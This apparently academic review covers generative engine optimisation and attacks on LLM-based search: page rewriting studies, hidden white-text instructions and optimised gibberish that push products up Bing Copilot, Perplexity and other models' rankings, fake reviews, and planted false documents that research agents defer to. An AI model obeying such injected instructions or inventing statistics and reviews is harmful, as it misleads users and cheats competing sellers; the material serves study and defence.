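The first GEO experiment measured how much of an answer a page accounts for. *GEO* (Aggarwal, Kalyan and colleagues, 2023) assembled 10,000 queries and saved the top five Google results for each. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered each query from the five pages, then answered again after a language model had rewritten one of them, chosen at random. The nine rewriting strategies were adding quotations, statistics, citations or keywords from the query; using technical terms or unusual words; and making the text more fluent, simpler or more authoritative.

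Their main measure, the position-adjusted word count, gives a page credit for every sentence that cites it, and more credit for earlier sentences:

score(*c*) = Σ |*s*| × e^(−pos(*s*)/*n*) ÷ total words in the answer

The sum runs over the sentences *s* that cite page *c*. |*s*| is the number of words in the sentence, pos(*s*) is its place in the answer, and *n* is the number of sentences. If a sentence cites several pages, they share its words equally. The researchers then rescaled the scores to add up to 100% across all the cited pages.

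Suppose an answer has four sentences of 20 words. The first cites page A, the next two cite page B, and the last cites page C. The four weights are e^(−1/4), e^(−2/4), e^(−3/4) and e^(−1), or about 0.78, 0.61, 0.47 and 0.37, which add up to 2.23. Page A therefore gets 0.78/2.23 = 35%, page B gets 48% and page C gets 17%. If the first and last sentences swap places, page C's score more than doubles to 35%, although the answer contains as many words from it as before.

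Without any rewriting, the chosen page scored 19.3% on average, close to the 20% that an equal split among five pages would give. Adding quotations raised the score to 27.2%, adding statistics to 25.2%, improving fluency to 24.7% and adding citations to 24.6%. An authoritative tone raised it only to 21.3%. Keyword stuffing, one of the relevance edits that helped in the study by Wan and colleagues, lowered it to 17.7%.

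The paper's widely repeated claim that GEO can raise visibility by "up to 40%" comes from the quotation result, where the score rose 41%, from 19.3 to 27.2. This is the relative gain from the best of nine strategies, in one model, for a page the model had already been given. It does not mean that 40% more answers would cite the page or that 40% more people would visit it. The researchers also tested Perplexity, where quotations raised the score from 24.1% to 29.1%. Martinez points out that they uploaded the texts as files, so this test did not involve finding the page either.

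A page can also gain only if others lose, because the scores always add up to 100%. When Aggarwal and colleagues added citations to all five pages at once, the share of the page Google ranked fifth rose by 115.1% and the share of the page ranked first fell by 30.3%. They present this as good news for small publishers. The percentages exaggerate the shift, though, because a page that starts with a small share can double it by gaining a few points.

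The additions did not have to be true. In one example from the paper, the rewritten page includes a "staggering 70%" rise in the use of robots, a figure missing from the original text. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*, reused the statistics strategy on 80 invented products. The strategy's prompt allows hypothetical data, and an automated checker found unsupported numbers in all 80 descriptions, compared with 6 of the 320 descriptions produced with four other methods. Such additions fail Martinez's test of authentic evidence.

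### Citation order and product rank

*C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) tested most of the same strategies on more than 1,900 queries. Three of the six subject areas were products (retail goods, video games and books) and three were questions (general web queries, news and debates). The researchers measured how many places earlier the model cited a page after the rewrite. By their count, only 3 of 54 combinations of strategy and subject area brought a statistically significant gain on GPT-4o mini, and none did on Claude 3.5 Haiku. All three gains were for products, and the largest was 0.36 places. Adding statistics moved a page back by 0.53 places on web questions and 0.80 on debates.

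By contrast, putting an unedited page first among the sources the model reads brought it forward by 2.77 places for retail goods and 0.87 for web questions. Puerto and colleagues conclude that conventional search optimisation, which tries to get a page ranked higher before the model reads it, still matters more than rewriting it for the model.

They attribute the difference from the first GEO study to that study's focus on word counts. This is a reasonable but partial explanation, because a page can supply a longer passage without the model citing it any earlier. They also argue that the position-adjusted scores in that study already show a general decrease. If they mean a decrease from the unedited page, that is wrong, since eight of the nine strategies raised the position-adjusted score. The two studies disagree on a narrower point. Rewriting gave a page more of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answer in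 the first study, but seldom made GPT-4o mini cite it sooner in the second.

The gains that Puerto and colleagues did find shrank as more competing pages adopted the same strategy, and approached zero when all of them did. This is unavoidable, because one page can move up in the citation order only if another moves down.

The choice of writer also affects product rankings. In *E-GEO*, Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) turned posts from a Reddit forum about durable goods into 13,746 shopping requests and paired each with ten Amazon listings. In 2,000 test cases, a language model rewrote one listing without seeing the request. Five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, ranked the ten listings before and after the rewrite.

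When the researchers gave models a one-sentence instruction to make the description rank higher, GPT-5's rewrites raised it by 0.56 places on average, while GPT-4o mini's lowered it by 0.36. Puerto and colleagues used GPT-4o mini for all their rewrites, so some of their disappointing results may be due to the model's poor rewriting rather than the strategies they tested.

More specific instructions often backfired. Bagga and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 fifteen different style instructions, including a short story that they expected to fail. Only four matched or beat the one-sentence request, and the best of these gained just 0.14 places. When GPT-5 did the ranking, an authoritative tone lowered a listing by 1.4 places and an advertising style lowered it by 2.0.

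### Sending the rewritten page back through search

These experiments all guarantee that the model reads the rewritten page. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) removed that guarantee in *SAGEO Arena*. They built a search system over 171,003 web pages, with a keyword retriever, a reranker and GPT-5 mini to write the answers. For each of 2,700 queries, they picked a page that had reached the model, rewrote it without reference to the query, put it back in the collection and ran the search again.

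On average, rewriting the body text reduced the share of pages that reached the retriever's top 20 by 9%, from 58% to 53%. The share that the reranker kept in its top ten fell by 16%, and the share that the model cited fell by 6%, from 50% to 47%. Pages often dropped out of the top 20 for simple reasons, as when one rewrite replaced "eating" with "alimentary routines", a phrase that hardly anyone searches for. The reranker penalised rewrites that moved the answer further down the page or broadened the topic.

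Kim and colleagues report the share of pages that reached the model and the share it cited. Dividing the second share by the first gives the citation rate among pages the model read, which is roughly what the fixed-context experiments measure.

| Rewrite | Reached the model | Cited | Cited, of those that reached it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Quotations added to the body | 90% | 47% | 52% |
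| Statistics added to the body | 90% | 48% | 53% |
| Technical terms in the body | 80% | 47% | 59% |
| Average of ten body rewrites | 84% | 47% | 56% |

The last column fits Martinez's explanation of why the first GEO study and this one disagree. Pages that reached the model did better after a rewrite, but so many dropped out beforehand that fewer were cited overall. The rewrite may not have caused all of the improvement in the last column, because the pages that still reach the model after a bad rewrite are probably the ones that matched the query best to begin with, and the model might have cited those more often anyway.

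The losses also depend on the experiment's design. Every page started in the reranker's top ten, so a rewrite could push a page out but could not bring one in. Even a harmless change of wording would push some pages out, and a control edit like Wan and colleagues' would show how many. The choice of retriever matters too. When Kim and colleagues switched from a retriever that compares words to one that compares meanings, the average loss from the top 20 fell from 9% to 2%. With a combination of the two, it was 5%. It is unknown which figure applies to commercial search products.

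Rewriting titles, headings, page summaries and machine-readable labels instead raised the share of pages retrieved in the top 20 by 22%, but it raised citations by only 2%. Chen and Koudas's ChatGPT data are consistent with a benefit from titles but not from machine-readable labels.

Kim and colleagues then designed a rewrite for the whole process. It puts names, numbers and key terms in the title and headings, states the main claim at the start of the body, and keeps each paragraph on the topic. Much of this is ordinary good editing. The citation rate rose from 50% to 58%, the best result in the study, even though 20% of the pages still failed to reach the model.

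### Rewriters that learn what a model prefers

Several groups have built rewriters that learn from a particular model's answers, because a fixed list of writing tips cannot adapt to each model. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (2025) introduced AutoGEO, one of the best known. It examines which documents a model uses in its answers, derives rules about what makes the model more likely to use a document, and applies those rules to instruct or train a rewriter. The paper also checks whether the answers remain useful, which the first GEO study did not.

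In the full search system of Kim and colleagues, AutoGEO did worse than any of the simple strategies. Its body rewrites cut the share of pages in the top 20 by 36% and citations by 22%. Only 58% of the pages reached the model, which cited about two-thirds of those, or 39% of all the pages. This is to be expected from a method that learned only from the last step, after retrieval. Its long rewrites suited the model but diluted the words that the keyword retriever matches. With the retriever that compares meanings, the share of pages in the top 20 fell by only 2%.

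Bagga and colleagues used a simpler form of learning. Their system tries a rewriting instruction on a batch of 100 listings, shows the resulting ranks to GPT-4.1, and asks it for a better instruction. After 20 batches, the new instructions beat the original fifteen in 63 of 75 combinations of instruction and ranking model. They also converged on similar advice, which was to keep the facts, use words buyers are likely to use, and make the text easy to scan.

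Most of this improvement came from undoing harm done by the original instructions. When GPT-5 did the ranking, only four of the fifteen improved instructions raised the listing above its unedited position, and the best gained 0.11 places. When Llama 4 Maverick did the ranking, fourteen of the fifteen helped, by up to 0.67 places. Rewrites that GPT-5 produced from the one-sentence request gained 0.41 places in GPT-5's ranking, so switching to a better writing model helped more there than improving the instruction.

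In the same study, the researchers instructed the ranking models to flag misleading listings and move them down. They started their own system from manipulative writing instructions, such as one to use extreme superlatives, and told it to avoid being flagged. By the end, the system had changed the superlative instruction into one for careful, factual prose. The instruction's flag rate fell from 100% to below 8%, and its effect on GPT-5's ranking went from a loss of 4.1 places to a gain of 0.5.

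Bagga and colleagues read this as evidence that the models reward better content and resist manipulation. That holds for manipulation visible in the text. A ranking model that reads only the listings can detect a boastful tone, but it may not be able to distinguish a false claim in a sober tone from a true one. Three volunteers checked 100 rewrites against the original listings and rated their faithfulness at 91 out of 100 on average, but those rewrites came from an ordinary instruction, not from one of the manipulative starting instructions. Attacks that aim directly at product rankings go much further.

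Newer rewriting methods are still mostly trained and tested on fixed sets of pages. *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (Ramakrishna and Andreopoulos, 2026) addresses the problem that publishers rarely know what users will ask. Its method extracts the people, things and relationships that a page mentions, looks up closely related concepts in a knowledge graph, and adds a short clause or sentence about important ones that are missing. This raised the word-based scores by up to 15.9% in the original set-up with five supplied pages, which the paper describes as the standard protocol. Such small additions might harm retrieval less than a full rewrite, but the test did not include retrieval.

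### Common tests for rewriting methods

Scores for different rewriters are hard to compare because one method may replace a whole page while another may only append a sentence. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Humanity's Last Choice* that every test should specify which part of the page a method may change, how it may change it, and which cue it is trying to strengthen. For instance, a test might let a method reorder a page's paragraphs to make the evidence more prominent, but not delete a caveat.

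They also want each result to include three measurements: how much visibility the page gained, whether the system still answered the user's question well, and how often the rewrite obeyed the rules. The third measurement would expose the invented statistics if the rules require support for new facts. The proposal contains no experiments, and nobody yet knows whether different research groups would apply its categories the same way.

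Kong and colleagues built a working public benchmark that meets some of these demands. Anyone can download descriptions and reviews of 80 invented products, rewrite them, and have the results published as web pages. The set of competing pages is then frozen so that later measurements are comparable. In the first round, each product had an original page and five rewrites with the same specifications. The researchers gave the pages' addresses to ChatGPT (running GPT-6), Gemini 3.6 Thinking and Grok, and asked for a ranking. Because the systems did not have to find the pages, this was still close to a fixed-context experiment, but it used much newer models than the other experiments did.

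A rewrite that does well with one model can do badly with another. CORE, a learned rewriter, repeatedly revises text according to the rankings it receives. ChatGPT ranked its version first for 76.3% of the products, Grok for 67.5% and Gemini for 66.3%, where chance would give 17%. They ranked the original page first for 2.5%, 0% and 10.0% of the products, respectively. But Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the same texts directly, ranked the original first for 44.9% of the products and gave CORE's version the worst average rank.

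CORE had an advantage on ChatGPT because the researchers had used ChatGPT's rankings to improve the versions that were not yet winning. Its lead on Gemini was fragile. With equal prices and shuffled page order, Gemini put CORE first for 82.5% of the products, but this fell to 23.8% when CORE's page was always last in the list and 28.8% when it was always first. CORE's position can hardly explain a drop in both cases, so Gemini's preference seems to depend on something the test did not control.

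The methods rewrote the seven customer reviews on each page as well as the description. An honest seller cannot edit what customers wrote, so the results overstate what honest rewriting could achieve. The automated checker would not catch this, because it checks only the numbers in the descriptions.

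## Attacks on recommendations, and the incentives of competing producers

An attacker starts with the recommendation they want, such as a particular camera in first place, and looks for any text that makes the model produce it. The text may be an instruction to the model, invented evidence, or gibberish that happens to work. In nearly all the published attacks, the researchers made sure the model would read the attacker's page.

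### Orders, gibberish and invented evidence

Kumar and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Manipulating Large Language Models to Increase Product Visibility*, promoted a product using text that means nothing to a person. They gave Llama 2, an open-weight model, a catalogue of ten invented coffee machines and a request for an affordable one. The attacker controlled one field in one machine's entry. An algorithm repeatedly replaced fragments of text in that field, using the model's parameters to find changes that made the model more likely to list that machine first. A $199 machine that the model had almost never recommended reached first place within 100 rounds of these replacements.

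At first, the string improved the machine's rank in only about 40% of trials when the researchers shuffled the catalogue. It became much more robust when they also shuffled the catalogue during optimisation. The method needs a model whose parameters the attacker can download.

Readable instructions are easier to produce. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines*, gave models the manufacturers' pages for eight real products in each of 50 categories. They then had a second model write and refine an instruction at the top of the lowest-ranked product's page. On average, this closed 58% of the gap to first place with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 83% with GPT-4 Turbo and 96% with Llama 3 70B. Without an attack, GPT-4 Turbo's rankings had depended heavily on product names and hardly at all on what the pages said, but it still followed instructions on those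 pages. The researchers also put the pages on a website and gave the addresses to a Perplexity model that could read the web. The attack closed 54% of the gap, but the model did not have to find the pages itself.

In *Adversarial Search Engine Optimization for Large Language Models*, Nestaas, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2024) attacked the public products Bing Copilot and Perplexity. They published pages about invented cameras, books and news outlets on their own website. On the one page the attacker controlled, they hid an instruction to the model in tiny white text. The pages ranked too low to appear in ordinary searches, so the researchers named the website in their requests.

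When the invented camera competed against cameras from brands such as Nikon and Fujifilm, Bing recommended it in 34.0% of answers without the hidden instruction and 59.4% with it. Bing recommended the real cameras in 57.9%. When two invented cameras competed, Bing was 2.5 times as likely to recommend the one with the instruction. Bing had recommended both every time before the attack, so the attack worked entirely by making it recommend the rival less often.

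The instruction can also be on a third party's page. In another test, one page contained an instruction to cite a particular invented newspaper and ignore all others. Bing complied at most 25% of the time, compared with 95% to 100% for instructions on a product's own page. But in 80% of the successful attacks, the answer did not mention the page with the instruction, so a competitor would struggle to find out what had happened.

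In one test that did not name a website, the researchers added a footnote to their laboratory's GitHub page claiming that the page was the only reliable source about the laboratory. The page already ranked near the top of searches about the laboratory. Both products found it and repeated the claim, and they often left out the laboratory's main website. This shows that an attack can work through an ordinary search, although few pages compete for a laboratory's name.

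Nestaas and colleagues also tested plugins, outside tools that a model can call, for example to fetch news. The attacker controlled the plugin's description, which is always part of the model's input. The attack made GPT-4 Turbo or Claude 3 Opus up to 7.2 times as likely to select a plugin over a comparable competitor. Wildly exaggerated claims about the plugin or its rivals were enough, even without any instruction to choose it, though mild praise was not.

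These success rates are for products from early 2024, and Microsoft told the researchers it was building further protections. Attacks that contain no instructions to the model have since become more effective. *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) introduced CORE, the rewriter that did well with ChatGPT in Kong and colleagues' benchmark of invented products. Jin, Zeng and colleagues collected the top ten Amazon results for each of 3,000 products and gave them to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 and Grok 3. The attacker could only add text to the tenth result. In CORE's main version, a language model drafts an argument for the target product, adds it to the listing and revises it based on the resulting ranking.

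The added text imitates either a shopper's reasoning or a customer's review. Without it, the tenth product never reached the top five. With whichever style worked better, the product reached the top five in 91.4% of trials and first place in 80.3%. CORE can also produce meaningless strings, much like those of Kumar and Lakkaraju, but these put the product first only about 35% of the time in categories such as toys and pet supplies. Instructions written with the method of Pfrommer and colleagues also did worse than the imitation reasoning and reviews. That comparison favours CORE, because the researchers wrote the instructions for a small open model and then transferred them, while CORE adjusted its text to the model under attack.

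CORE's results depend on testing each draft against the same nine competitors, but a live search may return different ones. Its text also does not work well on every model. Claude, for example, ranked it low in the benchmark by Kong and colleagues.

Jin and colleagues present the method as a way to help small businesses whose products appear low in the search results, but large brands can use it too. A review by someone who never bought the product is also false evidence, whoever benefits from it.

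### The producers' dilemma

If one seller can gain this way, competitors have a reason to copy it. Nestaas and colleagues tested four competing listings, varying how many carried an attack. A seller did better by attacking, no matter how many others were attacking. When all four attacked, every listing got fewer recommendations than when none did. Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything after reading several attacks. The sellers face a prisoner's dilemma, because attacking is the best choice for each of them but leaves them all worse off when everyone does it.

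*Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines* (Hu, 2025) formally models these incentives. Two sellers share a market worth 1. An attack costs *c* and succeeds with probability *p*. If only one attack succeeds, that seller takes the whole market. If both succeed, the market shrinks to a fraction β of its value because users trust the answers less, and the sellers split what remains. The table gives the payoffs for *p* = 0.6, *c* = 0.05 and β = 0.5, with seller A's payoff first.

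| | B refrains | B manipulates |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.20, 0.75 |
| A manipulates | 0.75, 0.20 | 0.36, 0.36 |

A lone manipulator expects 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 0.75. Seller A does better by manipulating, both when B refrains (0.75 against 0.50) and when B manipulates (0.36 against 0.20), and the same is true of B. If both manipulate, they lose a combined 0.28 compared with both refraining, 0.10 from the cost of the attacks and 0.18 from lost business. Without those losses, the attacks would cancel out, much as the gains in *C-SEO Bench* disappeared when every page used the same strategy. The model counts buyers who end up with a worse camera only if they stop buying, so it understates the harm.

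Sellers who compete month after month may have a reason to hold back. Suppose each refrains until the other attacks, and then attacks forever. Let δ be the weight a seller gives to next month's profit relative to this month's. Permanent restraint is worth *R*/(1 − δ), where *R* is the 0.50 from mutual restraint. Attacking is worth *T* + δ*Q*/(1 − δ), where *T* is one month at 0.75 and *Q* is the 0.36 that follows in every later month. Restraint therefore pays if

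δ ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *Q*) = 0.25/0.39 ≈ 0.64

At δ = 0.9, the seller holds back, because restraint is worth 5.00 and attacking is worth 3.99. At δ = 0.5, the seller attacks, because restraint is worth only 1.00 and attacking is worth 1.11.

This result holds only if sellers notice attacks quickly. Hu assumes that each seller learns at the end of every period whether the other attacked, but acknowledges that real sellers see only signs such as rankings, citations and traffic. If discovery takes *k* months, the attacker collects 0.75 for *k* months and the condition becomes δ^*k* ≥ 0.64. A seller with a monthly δ of 0.95 would then refrain only if rivals noticed within eight months.

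Li, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation* that a manipulated page can keep its facts intact and have the same statistics, citations and authoritative phrasing as a good page. A seller who loses a place in the ranking therefore can't easily tell whether a rival cheated, improved its page or got lucky.

Sellers also differ in patience. An established manufacturer could plausibly meet a threshold of 0.64 a month, but someone who opens a shop under a new name every season has little future business to lose. Hu shows that when sellers differ, the most tempted seller determines whether restraint holds.

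Restraint is harder still to sustain with many sellers. Among ten equal sellers, each earns 0.10 if all refrain from attacking, while a lone attacker expects 0.59. Under the same threat of permanent retaliation, the threshold for δ rises to about 0.91. This figure corrects Hu's formula for many sellers, which gives each attacker a winner's share even when its own attack fails. Hu also finds that restraint becomes easier as the number of attackers grows, but that result holds the number of sellers fixed, so it doesn't show that restraint is easier in crowded markets. Mutual restraint seems unlikely on the open web, where a new competitor can appear at any time.

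Hu concludes from the model that a defence can backfire by making attacks less likely to succeed. Suppose δ = 0.7, β = 0.5 and an attack costs 0.01. If attacks succeed 90% of the time, sellers refrain because a war of attacks would ruin the market. If a defence cuts the success rate to 50%, the war becomes less destructive and attacking becomes profitable. This is a concern only if the threat of retaliation was keeping sellers honest in the first place. If they were already attacking, the lower success rate reduces the expected loss of business from 0.405 to 0.125.

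Raising the cost of an attack has no such drawback. In the payoff table, manipulation is unprofitable even for a single month once it costs more than 0.30. Hu estimates real costs from the $15 to $450 that Pfrommer and colleagues spent running models in their experiments. For a group of queries that brings in $100,000 per period, even $450 is a cost of only 0.0045.

### When faking a cue pays

How hard a credibility cue is to fake also determines whether a model can rely on it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this problem as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting contestants. The Contestant sees the rule and can change its features, at a cost, before the Jury applies it. The Jury wants its decision to match the Contestant's original features. The Contestant changes its features only if the lowest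 cost of gaining acceptance is less than the value of being accepted.

Their example is a school that learns that children from homes with many books do well. If the school admits pupils on that basis, parents can buy books that nobody reads. The school can allow for this by raising its threshold. Suppose 50 books is the right threshold and admission is worth slightly more than the price of 20 books. If the school demands 70, families who began with fewer than 50 will find the extra books too expensive, while those who began with 50 or more will buy any they still need. The decisions are correct again, although some deserving families have paid for books they didn't want. No threshold would work if books were free, because every family could meet it.

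Keeping the rule secret offers limited protection. Hardt and colleagues note that secrets leak and that outsiders can often infer a rule from its decisions. CORE does this when it revises its text based on the rankings a model returns.

Economists have studied a similar condition since Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), which recent work such as *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (2026) cites. A costly signal separates good producers from bad ones when only the good ones gain more from sending it than it costs them.

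Suppose a citation is worth 3 to any producer, and a model treats a detailed product test as a sign of reliability. A reliable producer has already tested its product and pays 1 to write up the results, for a net gain of 2. An unreliable producer would have to pay 5 to fake a convincing test, for a net loss of 2, so it doesn't publish one. A published test is then good evidence of reliability. Once a language model can write the fake at a cost of 0.5, the unreliable producer gains 2.5 by publishing it. Both kinds of producer then publish tests, so a published test no longer distinguishes them.

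A cue usually loses its value gradually. If 90% of reliable pages and 10% of unreliable ones have some cue, its likelihood ratio is 9. If the cue is easy to fake and the share of unreliable pages with it rises to 45%, the ratio falls to 2, and at 90% it falls to 1.

The example also assumes that each fake earns only one citation. A fake that costs 5 makes a profit as soon as it earns two citations worth 3 each, so a cue that is expensive to fake may still be worth faking if the fake can be reused. For example, a network of invented review sites could support thousands of answers.

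The risk of exposure adds to the cost of faking. If faking itself costs 0.5 and a citation is worth 3, the expected penalty must exceed 2.5 to deter it. A publisher whose reputation is worth 50 is deterred when the chance of exposure is above 5%. Even certain exposure would not deter the owner of a disposable website worth 1. A long record is therefore useful partly because its owner has something to lose.

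The following table sorts common cues by what an unreliable producer would have to do to fake them.

| Cue | What faking it requires | How much a language model lowers the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Confident or neutral tone | Rewriting the page | Almost to zero |
| Statistics and references that nobody checks | Inventing them | Almost to zero |
| Customer reviews on the seller's own page | Writing them | Almost to zero |
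| References that the reader follows | Publishing the supporting sources as well | Partly |
| Agreement among unknown websites | Setting up sites and varying the wording | Mostly |
| Confirmation by an independent source with a reputation | Deceiving or paying that source | Little |
| Long public record of accuracy | Years of accurate publishing, or buying the publisher | Little |

How hard a cue is to fake depends on what the reader does with it. Inventing a reference takes almost no effort if the model only registers that one is present, but if the model opens the reference and checks who published it, the faker has to create or corrupt another source.

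*Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) provides evidence from a labour market of what happens when a cue becomes easy to produce. It studied Freelancer.com, where employers post short jobs and workers apply with cover letters. In April 2023 the site gave some of its paying members a tool that wrote a letter tailored to the job with one click. Before then, a well-tailored letter had predicted whether an employer would contact the worker. After the launch, the correlation between tailoring and contact fell by 51.8%. It fell even for letters written without the tool, as the theory predicts, because employers couldn't tell which letters the tool had written.

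The drop appeared within the first month and was larger among experienced employers. GPT-4 had come out a month before the tool, so the tool may not account for the whole drop, but either way AI had made tailoring easy. The employers adjusted without being told to. A language model's parameters don't change between training runs, so it may keep giving weight to a cue that is no longer informative unless its developer retrains it or instructs it otherwise.

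### The advantage to incumbents

The employers shifted their attention to workers' reputation scores, which summarise past jobs on the site. The correlation between a worker's score and being contacted rose by 22%. Cui and colleagues warn that this may favour established workers over newcomers, who have had no chance to build a score. The same objection applies to any search product that gives more weight to cues that are hard to fake, because many of these cues are also hard for honest producers to acquire.

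*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) measures this problem as "social burden", the average cost to deserving applicants of gaining acceptance. In the school example, it is the price of the unwanted books. The burden can also fall unevenly. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (2018) models groups that face different costs for the same change. An established brand might pay 1 for an independent laboratory test, while an equally honest newcomer pays 4. If a citation is worth 3, only the brand will buy the test, and a model that requires the test will exclude the newcomer.

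Models may already favour incumbents without any such requirement. Before the attack, Bing recommended the real cameras 1.7 times as often as the invented one, probably because of brand recognition, according to Nestaas and colleagues. Fame is a poor substitute for a record of accuracy, so judging producers by their record instead might help some newcomers and hurt some famous brands.

Treating a missing cue as weak evidence partly answers the objection. Suppose 40% of reliable sources have a long record, but only 2% of unreliable ones do. If a source starts with a 50% chance of being reliable, having a long record raises that chance to 95%, while lacking one lowers it only to 38%, because most reliable sources lack one too. A model that reasoned this way would not dismiss a new source as false, but it might still leave the source out of its answer, since products such as ChatGPT cite only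 a few of the pages they consult.

A newcomer can also seek confirmation from a source that already has a track record, such as a testing organisation that buys products anonymously. This takes weeks, instead of the years needed to build its own track record. But the more that models rely on a few such organisations, the more a producer would gain by bribing one.

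## Experiments that plant false documents where research agents search

In most of the attacks described so far, the model was given the attacker's page at the start. A search agent can keep searching after it finds a false claim, so it may discover that the claim is wrong. To measure how often that happens, researchers add a false document to a collection that also contains the correct information, let an agent search it, and compare the agent's answers with those it gives without the false document.

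### One false summary among true records

*DRNoise* (2026) contains 100 research tasks, each with two chains of records that lead to the same answer. The records include ledgers, rosters and compliance logs, and none of them states the answer by itself. For each task, the researchers also wrote one ordinary-looking document that states a false answer outright. Every agent does each task with and without this document, while the question, the true records and a large background collection stay the same.

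One task asks which supplier had a valid safety certificate at the end of March 2024 and made its three deliveries that month on schedule. The answer is Brindle Components. An agent can find Brindle's code, V-73, in a vendor directory, then use it to look up when the certificate expires and compare the shipments' scheduled and actual arrival times. It also has to rule out the other suppliers. A second chain of evidence leads to Brindle through payment accounts and gate records. The false document is a review in a trade publication that says a different supplier, Orison Fabrication, met both conditions. One late delivery or an expired certificate is enough to refute the review, so ruling out Orison takes less evidence than confirming Brindle.

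Five models used the same search tool for up to 100 rounds. The tool returned excerpts from five documents per query. The table gives averages over three runs. Conditional deference is the share of tasks on which a model switched to the planted answer, among those it answered correctly when the false document was absent.

| Model | Correct without the false document | Correct with it | Drop in points | Conditional deference |
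|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 70.3 | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 87.7 | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 81.0 | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 66.0 | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 7.3 | 61.3% |

Qwen3-32B has the smallest drop only because it could do few of the tasks to begin with.

In one GPT-5.4 run that the researchers examined in more detail, the model answered 81 tasks correctly without the false document. With the document, it switched to the planted answer on 68 of those, stayed correct on 12 and was wrong in some other way on one. It also gave the planted answer on all 19 tasks it had failed without the document. Leaving out the ten yes-or-no tasks, where any wrong answer counts as deference, does not lower the deference rate, which stays at 87% or higher.

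The effect also appeared with other software. In MiroFlow, a different agent framework, GPT-5.4's score fell from 70% to 22% in a single run. With a keyword retriever in the original framework, GPT-5.4 answered only 23 tasks correctly without the false document, and it changed its answer on all 23 when the researchers added the document.

### Finding a refutation and using it

An agent can give the false answer because it stopped before seeing anything that contradicts the claim, or because it saw the contradiction and gave the false answer anyway. *DRNoise* separates these cases with a formula:

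d = (1 − r) × d₀ + r × d₁

Here d is the probability that the agent gives the false answer, and r is the probability that it finds a refutation before it stops. The value of d is d₀ if the agent has not found a refutation and d₁ if it has. If r = 0.4, d₀ = 0.9 and d₁ = 0.2, the agent gives the false answer with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62. Doubling r to 0.8 lowers this to 0.34, while halving d₁ lowers it only to 0.58.

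A refutation may take several steps to find. Suppose it takes m steps, the agent stops with probability s before each search, and each search completes a step with probability p. With no limit on searches, the probability of reaching the refutation is

r = [(1 − s)p / (s + (1 − s)p)]^m

For s = 0.2, p = 0.5 and m = 4, r is (0.4/0.6)⁴, or about 20%. If the agent gives the false answer whenever it stops early, it is wrong about 80% of the time. A larger search budget would not help, because the agent chooses to stop early. The same agent could do every task perfectly in the clean collection, provided it stops early only after seeing a ready-made answer. High scores on ordinary research tasks are therefore weak evidence of how well an agent handles a planted answer.

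GPT-5.4's search records partly fit this account. The model's average number of searches per task fell from 7.1 to 4.5 when the false document was present, and the number of tasks in which it retrieved a complete chain of records fell from 45 to 16.

But early stopping can't be the whole explanation. At least 10 of the 16 runs with a complete chain still ended on the false answer, and those 10 were among the 68 tasks that switched to it. When the researchers skipped the search and gave GPT-5.4 all the records along with the false document, it answered correctly in 91 of 100 tasks and gave the false answer in only 8. The model can evidently reconcile the records when it has them all at once, but does so much less reliably when they arrive in pieces over several searches. The sample of 16 runs is small, though, and the agent saw excerpts, so some of these runs may have missed the decisive line.

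In another supplier task, the agent gave the planted answer, Rook Machining, even after finding evidence against it. By the seventh search, the agent had retrieved records showing that a rival met both conditions and that a Rook shipment due at 11:30 had arrived at 12:06. The ninth search returned the late arrival again. In a different task, the agent stopped after two searches without finding anything that could settle the question. The researchers picked these cases as illustrations, so the cases don't show which kind of failure is more common.

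*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* reports a wider gap between the answers models reject when checking and the ones they use when answering. On problems with logical constraints, models that correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it still adopted it in 93% to 100% of cases when they had to answer themselves.

In other tests, most errors come from failing to find the evidence. *EchoSpec* (Yang, Zeng and Li, 2026) measured quantities close to r, d₀ and d₁ for an agent using Qwen2.5 7B to search a Wikipedia collection that contained eight paraphrased copies of a false claim. Among questions it had previously answered correctly, the agent gave the false answer 69.7% of the time when it missed the passage with the true answer and 30.8% of the time when it retrieved it. It retrieved that passage in 20.1% of runs, so the overall deference rate was about 62%, of which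 about 6 percentage points came from runs that had the passage.

Agents can also retrieve a page without reading the relevant part. Ganguly (2026), *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, replayed models' earlier mistakes to them and then varied the evidence they received. When the right page came first in the search results, the agents often did not open the decisive source. Inserting the decisive passage into the conversation raised accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 for Nemotron, compared with inserting a neutral passage. Even with the decisive passage, Nemotron used up its searches without answering in 19 of 51 cases.

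In *DRNoise*, only specific instructions recovered much of the lost score. Asking GPT-5.4 to verify its answer against the evidence and keep searching raised its score with the false document from 12 to 28 out of 100 and lowered conditional deference from 84.0% to 69.1%. A more detailed instruction warned that some documents might be summaries that state an answer directly, and told the model to follow the underlying records if the two disagreed. This raised the score to 67 and lowered conditional deference to 19.8%. Requiring at least two independent records gave a score of 64.

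The detailed instructions essentially describe the attack, and the researchers present them as a probe of what the model can do, not as a fair test of a defence. The instructions work because the planted document is always a summary. An attacker who expected them could plant a false delivery record instead.

### From closed collections to the open web

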